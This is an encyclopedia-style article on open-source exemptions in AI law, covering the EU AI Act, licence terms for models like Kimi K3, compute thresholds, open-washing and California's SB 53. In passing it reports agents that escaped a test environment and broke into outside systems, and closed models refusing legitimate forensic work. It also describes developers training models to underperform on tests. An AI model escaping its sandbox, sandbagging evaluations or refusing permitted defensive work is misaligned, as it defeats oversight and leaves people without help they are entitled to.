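# Open-source exemptions in AI regulation and their long-term effects on misuse rules

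## Open-weight models, misuse rules and what an exemption lifts

An open-source exemption in AI regulation frees developers who publish their AI models from some or all of the duties that other developers bear. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains such exemptions. Elsewhere, a threshold or definition that doesn't mention open source often has the same effect. The exemptions matter most for misuse rules, the legal duties and prohibitions meant to stop people from using AI to cause harm, because a developer that publishes a model gives up most of its means of controlling what people do with it. Critics object that the law imposes the lightest duties on the models that are hardest to control. Supporters reply that lawmakers designed many of the lifted duties for companies that run a service, and that heavier duties would prevent the benefits of open release.

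### Weights, and the steps from closed to open

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers it learns in training. A training program feeds the model large amounts of text, compares its predictions with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. For the largest models, this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Regulators measure the scale of this work as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, written in FLOP (10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros). Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Anyone with the weights, some software and enough hardware can do this without further help from the developer. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, using a small fraction of the original compute.

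A developer can keep all of this private, or offer the model as a hosted service, where customers send requests to the developer's servers without access to the weights. Some developers give the weights only to selected partners. An open-weight release lets anyone download them, usually under a licence, while the developer withholds some or all of the training recipe. A fully open-source release adds the training data and code, though ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that definitions of full openness vary.

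Very few prominent models meet the definition of open-source AI kept by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included the required information about training data. A public consortium in Switzerland has, however, released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Someone who wants to alter a model for harmful ends doesn't need the training data, so for misuse the important step is publishing the weights. The label may matter more in law, because an exemption for "open-source AI" could cover most downloadable models or almost none, depending on how the statute defines the term.

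### Kimi K3 and its successor

One useful example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI opened to customers as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and six points above GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

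On 27 July Moonshot put the full weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. The files total about 1.56 terabytes and would fit on a single two-terabyte drive, but running the model takes much more expensive equipment.

Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 under its own licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, with two commercial conditions. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence's only rule on misuse is that use must comply with applicable law. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recalled that the licence for K2, the model's 2025 predecessor, had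 added only the display condition to a standard permissive text. K3's commercial terms are therefore stricter. K3 is plainly an open-weight model, but it is doubtful that it counts as open-source AI, because its licence puts a condition on companies that sell access to models as a service.

Stronger open-weight models have appeared since. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro took the lead in September (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). Moonshot took it back with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more training after the initial run. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Its score of 55 on the Intelligence Index can't be compared with K3's 57, because Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* uses a later version of the index.

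The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by taking each open model's score on an index built for comparisons over time and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights were released and 95 days when K3 was released. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

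Open-weight models now lag closed ones by about three months, and that figure is probably the low end. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026 on its own index. The lag is longer in hacking ability, which bears more directly on misuse. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October, before K3.1 Pro's weights were out. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in the summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that some of the apparent catching up comes from familiarity with well-known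 tests. All of these estimates measure from a closed model's public release, and companies may have had the same capability internally for some time before that.

### What a developer can do about misuse

Between 16 and 27 July, every request to K3 passed through a service that Moonshot could control, as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models. After that, anyone with the files and the hardware could run K3 without Moonshot knowing.

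| Measure against misuse | Model runs only on the developer's servers | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Available, and the developer can revise it in later versions | Available before publication only |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Available and open to correction | Comes with the weights, but others can remove it |
| Filter requests and answers | Available | Only if whoever runs the model chooses to |
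| Monitor for patterns of misuse | Available | Lost for copies run elsewhere |
| Suspend an account | Available | Lost for copies run elsewhere |
| Withdraw the model | Available | The developer can take down its own files, and other copies remain |

Refusal training offers only weak protection once a model's weights are published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that people who hold the weights can bypass or remove the safeguards with little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident while fine-tuning. Published copies also cannot be recalled. If a dangerous capability is discovered after release, the developer of a closed model can disable it for all users, but the publisher of an open model can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it.

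Licence terms do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway. To enforce a licence, a developer has to find out who broke it, and it receives no usage reports from downloaded copies.

That leaves the precautions a developer takes before publication. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that K3.1 Pro would not exceed the hacking ability of existing freely available models. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. In this case, filtering lowered the score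 by about ten points, which was small beside the gain of about 57 points from the extra training.

A host's control over a model can also block legitimate users. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help contain the attack. ComplexDiscovery reports that leading American closed models had refused to process the forensic data because they could not distinguish the defender from the attacker.

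### Whom misuse rules bind

One company usually trains a closed model, runs it and keeps the customer accounts, so a lawmaker can place nearly every duty on that company. Publishing a model's weights splits those roles among people who may never have dealt with one another, so it matters a good deal which of them a rule names.

Rules for developers cover how a model is made and released. They include requirements to test it for dangerous capabilities, build in safeguards, document it and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act imposes duties of this kind for systemic-risk models, its term for the most capable general-purpose models. Open-source exemptions apply mainly to developer rules.

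A host stores weights for others to download, as Hugging Face does, or runs a model on its own machines for paying customers, as cloud companies do. Rules can require hosts to check who their customers are, keep records, or take down files. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 Interim Measures, which regulate generative AI services, apply to both open and closed models.

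Deployers are organisations that build a model into a product or use it in their operations, such as a bank with an automated adviser. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model takes over work the developer would otherwise do, including monitoring and patching, whether or not the law requires it.

Most rules for users, such as the laws against fraud, hacking and threats, are older than AI. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled computer crimes under existing statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An exemption for developers does not change these laws. However, they take effect mainly after the harm, and they depend on finding the culprit, which is harder when there is no account or log.

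### Four forms of exemption

The broadest form is full exclusion, where the law does not apply to open-source AI at all. Who is exempt then depends on how the law defines open source. A definition that requires only downloadable weights would free Moonshot, the developer of K3, from every duty in the law, but one that requires a licence free of commercial conditions would leave all those duties in place, because K3's licence has such conditions.

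An exemption can lift some duties and leave the rest in place. The EU AI Act exempts qualifying open-source models from two of the four core duties on general-purpose models, unless they are systemic-risk models.

A law can exclude open-weight models through a threshold or definition without mentioning openness. Suppose a law's duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would fall below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would cross the threshold at roughly 16 trillion tokens. Definitions can also exclude open-weight models, since a statute that regulates "services" may not cover a company that only posts files.

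An exclusion from a review procedure lets open-weight models skip a particular check, typically government testing before release, but leaves the law's other duties in place. The 2026 federal testing exemption in the United States is an example. Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary programme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Testers who find a problem in a closed model after its release can still get it fixed, but with an open-weight model, a finding can change what people download only if it comes before publication.

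An exemption's effect on misuse depends more on the kind of duty it lifts than on its form. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot monitor its use on other people's computers or suspend those users' accounts. A law that required every developer to do so would effectively ban publishing weights. Exempting open-weight developers from this duty removes no protection they could have provided, although use will go unmonitored unless someone else takes on the task. But they can test models, filter data and write documentation as well as closed developers can, and these are the only misuse measures fully under their control, so exempting them from these duties does remove protection. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models follows this division. Özcan and colleagues describe it as allowing for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release and steering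 their developers towards pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

### The reasons legislators give

The preamble to the EU AI Act says that openly licensed models contribute to research and innovation and offer growth to the European economy. It also asks for simpler compliance for small companies, so that the cost does not deter them. The US government puts more emphasis on competition. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models let start-ups build without depending on a closed provider. Technology companies make the same arguments. A letter against "premature restrictions on open models", published on 24 July 2026, had 77 signatories within days, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. ComplexDiscovery notes that many of them had a commercial stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run downloaded models.

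These are reasons to want open models, but they justify lifting a misuse rule only if the rule would do more harm than it prevents. To judge that, a legislator needs an estimate of marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. A Stanford-led policy brief of 2023 made marginal risk central to the debate and argued that the evidence of added danger was thin compared with the alarm. The argument from compliance costs is narrower than the others. It applies to a volunteer who posts a fine-tuned model for free but hardly to the maker of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so it favours an exemption based on size over one based on openness. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, would distinguish models by capability. He replied to the July letter by calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities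 "a public good" and asking for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

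## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one open-source exemption for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component inside it, which many systems can share. An openly licensed system is exempt from the Act unless it belongs to one of three regulated groups. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from two documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The Act's strongest duties on misuse apply only to systemic-risk models, including openly licensed ones.

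### Openly licensed systems

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act currently exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. The Act still covers high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment, education and law enforcement; prohibited practices, such as social scoring; and systems subject to transparency duties under Article 50. Those duties require providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine and to mark synthetic images, sound and text as artificial. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text with the latest changes marked.

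Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe Article 2(12) as a total exemption. But the exemption has little practical effect, because closed systems outside the three groups it excludes, such as spam filters and photo-sorting programs, also have almost no duties under the Act. Most of the systems that worry people, such as chatbots and image generators, fall under Article 50 and so lose the exemption.

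An open licence on a model doesn't exempt products built from it. A company that builds an open model into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has the same obligations as a competitor using a closed model.

### Openly licensed models

The rules for models have their own chapter, which only the European Commission enforces. The Commission explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that uploads such a model to a public repository places it on the EU market, even if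 it charges nothing and has no office in Europe. The company, not the repository, is then the "provider", the Act's word for the party with the main duties.

Article 53(1) gives providers four core duties, and Article 53(2) lifts two of them for openly licensed models. Article 54(6) lifts the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative. Both exemptions also require the provider to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

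| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative (foreign providers) | Lifted | Applies |
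| Cooperate with the Commission | Applies | Applies |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Does not apply, and would not apply to a closed model of this class | Applies |

The legislators explained their choices in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble that guide interpretation. In Recital 102, they cite the economic benefits of open models and argue that a provider is transparent enough if it publishes the weights and explains the architecture and use. Under Recital 103, providers who make money from the release don't qualify for the exemption. *Recital 104*, on the European Commission's site, explains that exempt providers still need a training summary and a copyright policy because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright.

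The same reasoning could apply to technical documentation, a duty that the Act does lift. This documentation must describe how the developer tested the model and what the tests found, and the weights reveal neither. For misuse, this is the main loss. In the exemption's defence, outsiders can test published weights themselves, which they can't do with a closed model, and the Commission can still demand the provider's cooperation. But the Commission would start without a record that the developer of a comparable closed model has to keep. If the developer is outside the EU, the Commission may also have no one in the EU to contact, because the exemption lifts the duty to appoint a representative who can answer on the provider's behalf.

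The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Recital 104 says only that transparency and an open licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse a provider from its obligations. Presumably this is because publishing a model may partly document it, but doesn't test it for dangerous capabilities or reduce them.

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can contest its classification as a systemic-risk model by showing that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve, which could in time help open-weight developers, whose models trail the best closed ones by months. However, the Commission won't lift the classification because of a model's safeguards, and it can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

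The exemption therefore matters less for misuse than the compute threshold, which cheaper training is weakening. Developers of both open and closed models have to assess systemic risks only if training used more than 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates the model.

### Which licences qualify

The Act doesn't define a "free and open-source licence" in detail, so most of the definition comes from the European Commission's guidelines. A licence must grant the rights to obtain the model, use it, modify it and redistribute it with or without changes. A model whose licence omits any of these rights doesn't qualify for the exemption. The Commission accepts conditions that require users to credit the developer or to pass the model on under comparable terms. Developers may also check users' identities for security, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

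Some popular licence terms disqualify a model:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistribution
- a requirement for an additional licence once a product passes a certain number of users
- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The guidelines are more lenient about safety restrictions. They allow a licence to forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. A developer can therefore prohibit weapons work in its licence and probably keep the exemption, whereas it would lose the exemption if it banned commercial use. This allowance is in tension with the guidelines' statement that a licence should allow use without restrictions other than attribution and share-alike terms.

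The EU definition also requires less information about training data than the Open Source Initiative's. Developers need to publish only a summary of the data, which they must do with or without the exemption. The sixteen open releases that failed the Initiative's definition for lack of data information could still qualify in the EU if their licences were free enough.

A developer that meets every licence condition can still lose the exemption by monetising the model. The Commission interprets monetisation broadly to include selling the model, offering it free to academics while charging businesses, making users buy support to get access, and hosting it exclusively on a website that charges or shows advertisements. Requiring users to provide personal data for access also counts, unless the data is used only for the model's security. A developer may sell optional support, extra tools or a premium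 version, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation.

These rules allow the most common business model for open weights, in which a company publishes a model and also sells access to it on its own servers. They exclude companies that try to earn money from other people's use of the weights.

### Kimi K3 under the guidelines

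Kimi K3's licence illustrates the difference. It generally grants the four rights, subject to two commercial conditions. Moonshot's paid service doesn't rule out the exemption, because users can get the weights elsewhere for free. One of the conditions requires large products to display the name "Kimi K3", which is a form of attribution. This condition is less clear-cut because it applies only above a certain scale, but it doesn't require anyone to obtain another licence. K2's licence, which had only this condition, would probably qualify for the exemption.

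K3's other condition requires larger companies to get an agreement from Moonshot before they sell access to models as a service. This combines two terms that the European Commission lists as disqualifying, a restriction triggered by size and a separate commercial licence for a specific use. If Moonshot charges for the agreement, that is also monetisation. On the Commission's reading, K3 is therefore not open-source AI, so Moonshot owes all four core duties and needs a representative in the EU.

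If K3's training exceeded 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot would have the full set of systemic-risk duties under any licence. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is more likely to exceed that threshold. The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so the total for K3.1 Pro includes all the compute Moonshot used for K3.

The condition that disqualifies Moonshot from the exemption protects the company's revenue from large cloud hosts. It is unrelated to safety, and removing it would make K3 no easier or harder to misuse.

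### When a modifier becomes a provider

Thousands of people publish modified versions of open-weight models, and the Act doesn't specify when one of them becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

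A modifier who crosses the threshold has documentation and copyright duties only for the part they changed. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new version is too, and the modifier must test it, reduce its risks and report incidents.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach this level today. Fine-tuning a model of K3's size on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, and a third of 10^25 FLOP is more than 50,000 times that. Removing a model's refusal training can take far less data. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open systemic-risk model and posts the result would therefore not become its provider under the compute test.

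The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes the systemic risk significantly however little compute it takes. Unless the Commission does so, the original provider remains responsible. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will affect the model's risks. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of its safeguards, when it assesses the model before publication.

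### How the exemption was negotiated

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no exemption for open source. It regulated AI mainly by its use and hardly mentioned general-purpose models. In 2022 the member state governments, negotiating in the Council, started to add duties for general-purpose AI. That August, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution warned that the draft would expose open-source developers to legal liability and concentrate AI development in large companies. The governments adopted their common position in December, a few days after ChatGPT was released.

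In its June 2023 position, the European Parliament introduced an exemption for open-source AI components, with much the same exceptions as today's Article 2(12). It explicitly withheld this exemption from foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models, and required their developers to assess and reduce risks whatever the licence. Organisations of authors, musicians and publishers were pressing for disclosure of training data, and the Parliament also required developers to summarise the copyrighted material they used for training.

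GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several other organisations responded in July with a joint paper. They asked lawmakers to define open-source components clearly, to confirm that sharing work in public repositories doesn't trigger the Act, and to make the duties for foundation models proportionate to how the models are developed, but they did not ask for a blanket exemption.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral AI, a French start-up known for its open-weight models, argued publicly that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules. Under the compromise reached in December 2023, all foundation models would have light duties, with relief for open-source models, and the most capable models would also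 have duties to manage risk, with no relief for open source. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May.

The compromise gave supporters of open source relief from duties that were already light. Their opponents kept the duties that matter most for misuse, and rights holders kept the requirement to publish a summary of training data. In February 2024, between the compromise and the final votes, Mistral launched its strongest model as a closed service, with Microsoft as a distributor. Some members of the Parliament then questioned whether the earlier lobbying had been about open source.

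### The 2026 amendments

The legislators amended the Act two years later through a simplification law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament adopted the text, already agreed with the Council, on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It left Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) and the 10^25 threshold unchanged.

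*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mostly changed the Act's timing. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output.

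These changes altered what the exemption covers without changing its wording, because Article 2(12) defines its exceptions by reference to other parts of the Act. An open-source recruitment tool is still outside the exemption, but it has no high-risk duties until December 2027. The Omnibus also tightened the rules by adding two prohibitions, including one on "nudification" systems, and both automatically cover openly licensed systems. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

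The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. Companies can still follow the code for general-purpose models to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can't use general validity to impose the code's terms, including its recommended pre-release safeguards for open-weight models, on developers who decline to sign. Those developers have to show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

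### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros. Under the guidelines, the higher of the two amounts applies. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

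The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty providers received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned the risks of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to providers that had not published a training summary or joined the AI Office's voluntary talks. Open-source developers also have copyright and transparency duties, so an open licence doesn't protect them from requests about those duties. The Commission hasn't published the full list of recipients, so it isn't known how many were open-weight developers (虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026).

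The best-documented cases involve closed models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned both companies about agents that had broken into outside organisations during the summer, after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, partly because it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment. This particular doubt ends when an open-weight model is released, because a commercial developer that uploads the weights for download in the EU has placed the model on the market.

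On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But neither the Commission nor the developer can retrieve copies of open weights, so enforcing the Act is useful mainly before publication. The publicly known enforcement steps so far have been requests for information.

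### The economics of a legal definition of openness

A developer that wants an exemption has a reason to choose the cheapest release that meets the definition. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse this choice as a game between two companies. A developer owns a general-purpose model with performance α₀, and a specialist can fine-tune it for a particular field, raising its performance to α₁. Before they act, a regulator announces an openness threshold θ between 0 and 1 and a penalty p, which represents the developer's cost of meeting the regulatory requirements if its model is less open than θ.

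The companies first bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, a number ω between 0 and 1. Finally the specialist decides how much to improve it. Revenue is equal to the final performance α₁, and the payoffs are:

- Developer: (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p is due only if ω is below θ.
- Specialist: (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

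As the developer opens its model, it trades its share of the revenue, δ, for reputation, ε. It pays more to document and release the model (α₀ω) but less to host it, because the specialist takes on the running cost c. The specialist pays less to improve a more open model. If the model is almost closed, ω is close to zero and any improvement is prohibitively expensive.

Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist. The specialist's best response is to improve performance by ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2, or to walk away if running the model would cost more than the specialist's share of the revenue. Anticipating this, the developer chooses between staying closed and paying the penalty, or opening the model up to the threshold θ. Reaching the threshold costs the developer θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁), which is the lost revenue plus release costs, minus the reputation gained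 and the hosting costs saved. The developer stays closed and pays if the penalty is smaller than this amount, and opens the model exactly to θ if it is larger.

Suppose performance is 1 before and after fine-tuning, revenue is split evenly, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. Reaching a threshold of 0.2 then costs the developer 0.278, and reaching 0.3 costs 0.417. If the penalty is 0.3, the developer meets the lower threshold but keeps the model closed under the higher one, so the stricter definition produces less openness.

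The equilibria fall into three types, depending on the strength of the model and the rule. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer pays the penalty, the model becomes no more open, and both companies are worse off. An extreme rule can make the developer withdraw its model. When the base model is weak, some rules make both companies better off because the specialist's improvements create enough revenue to share. Qiu and colleagues find a range of such rules at a performance of 0.1, where without regulation the model stays almost closed and the companies earn 0.047 and 0.049. When the base model is stronger, an effective rule mostly transfers value between the companies. At a performance of 1, a higher threshold gives the specialist more and the developer less.

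In the EU, p is the cost of preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative, plus the risk of a fine for failing to do so. That is little for a company with a valuable model, so the game predicts that such a company would give up the exemption if qualifying for it meant losing much revenue. Moonshot's licence for K3 is consistent with this prediction, although nothing shows that the company had European law in mind. For a systemic-risk model, the duties are the same at every level of openness, so the penalty does not affect the developer's choice and the exemption gives it no reason to open the model further.

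The results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, openness is a single number that the regulator can observe perfectly. There is one developer and one specialist, both calculate correctly, and their costs follow the formulas above. The model omits misuse and competition between developers, although competition is an obvious motive for releasing weights. Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and performance are generally beneficial, and acknowledge that a real regulator would have to consider safety risks. Their model can help a legislator who has decided to encourage openness, but it can't show whether an exemption is worth the harm it might allow.

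### Open-washing

In the game, a developer can stop at the threshold but can't pretend to have reached it. Yew and colleagues study what happens when companies can exploit the wording. They use the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. When a company claims the benefits of open source while contributing little of value to others, the practice is known as open-washing. It can take several forms:

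- withholding parts of the technology or its documentation
- limiting access through sign-up forms or restrictive licences
- releasing a model that is too expensive for most people to run, or that needs specialised hardware
- leaving out safety classifiers, watermarking or tools for explaining the model's output

The Commission's guidelines, published shortly after Yew and colleagues' analysis, closed some of these routes. Restrictive licences now clearly disqualify a model, and developers have to publish enough about a model's architecture and use for others to work with it. They can still require users to fill in a sign-up form if it serves security. The guidelines set no limit on what a model may cost to run, so a model can qualify even if its weights fill more than a terabyte and need a rack of expensive chips.

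The last form, releasing a model without its safeguards, matters most for misuse. A developer can run its hosted service behind filters that block dangerous requests, then publish the same model's weights without the filters. The conditions for the exemption cover the licence, the weights and information about the model, but do not require the developer to release its safeguards. If they did, anyone who downloaded the model could still switch the safeguards off, but honest companies building on it could use them.

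A developer may also claim the exemption for strategic reasons. Releasing a model openly can attract researchers and bring unpaid improvements from outside programmers. A developer can also give a model away to undercut a rival that depends on selling one, which critics call "AI dumping". Yew and colleagues think the exemption may subsidize such conduct. Whether that is a problem depends on what one wants from the exemption, since the rival's customers may welcome a free model.

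Developers lose the exemption when their models reach the systemic-risk threshold, which gives them a reason to stay below it. Yew and colleagues expect some to report only the benchmarks on which their models look unimpressive, or to train models to underperform when tested. Others might distil a small model from a large one, and the guidelines don't count the large model's training compute toward the small one's total.

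This analysis assumes that companies act rationally and that compliance is expensive enough to be worth avoiding. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to 400,000 euros for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. The open-source exemption for models saves only part of that, which weakens the incentive to claim it falsely. Because the Act was new, they had little direct evidence and relied on precedents from other fields. Chrysler, for example, designed a car so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules, then imported it as a passenger car to avoid the tax on trucks. The precedents make open-washing plausible but aren't enough to estimate how common it will be. Yew and colleagues propose using technical standards to specify exactly what a developer must release, and how, to qualify for the exemption.

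## Laws that spare open-weight models without naming them

California, New York, Illinois, China and South Korea have adopted AI rules with no exemption for open-source AI. Many open-weight developers still escape the main duties because those duties depend on factors that tend to differ between open and closed developers, such as revenue, control over the copies in use, or whether anyone offers the model as a service. Restrictions under American export law similarly depend on whether a model's weights are already public.

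### Compute and revenue tests

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's main AI safety law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

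| Duty under SB 53 | Under 10^26 operations | Over 10^26, revenue up to 500 million dollars | Over 10^26, revenue above 500 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
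| Pay up to 1 million dollars per violation | No | No | Yes |

Publishing the weights does not by itself reduce these duties. The California Legislature defined deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes posting it for download. An earlier draft, described in *SB 53 FAQs*, would also have required large developers to publish and follow a safety policy whether or not they released their models openly.

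The revenue test is less neutral in practice. A start-up could raise three billion dollars from investors, spend much of it on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, publish the weights, and earn 40 million dollars a year from customer support. It would have to publish a short report on the model and report incidents, but not publish an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor with an equally capable model and 600 million dollars in subscription revenue would have to publish that assessment. Such a start-up is plausible, since Reflection AI, an American company, raised two billion dollars in October 2025 to build open-weight models, before it had released a large one.

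Giving a model away usually brings in less money than selling access to it, so open-weight developers are more likely to stay under the 500-million-dollar revenue threshold. But affiliates' revenue counts too, so Meta and Alibaba can't get under the threshold by counting their AI laboratories' revenue separately. A company that can pay for 10^26 operations can presumably also afford a risk assessment, which weakens the argument that a revenue test spares small companies paperwork they can't afford.

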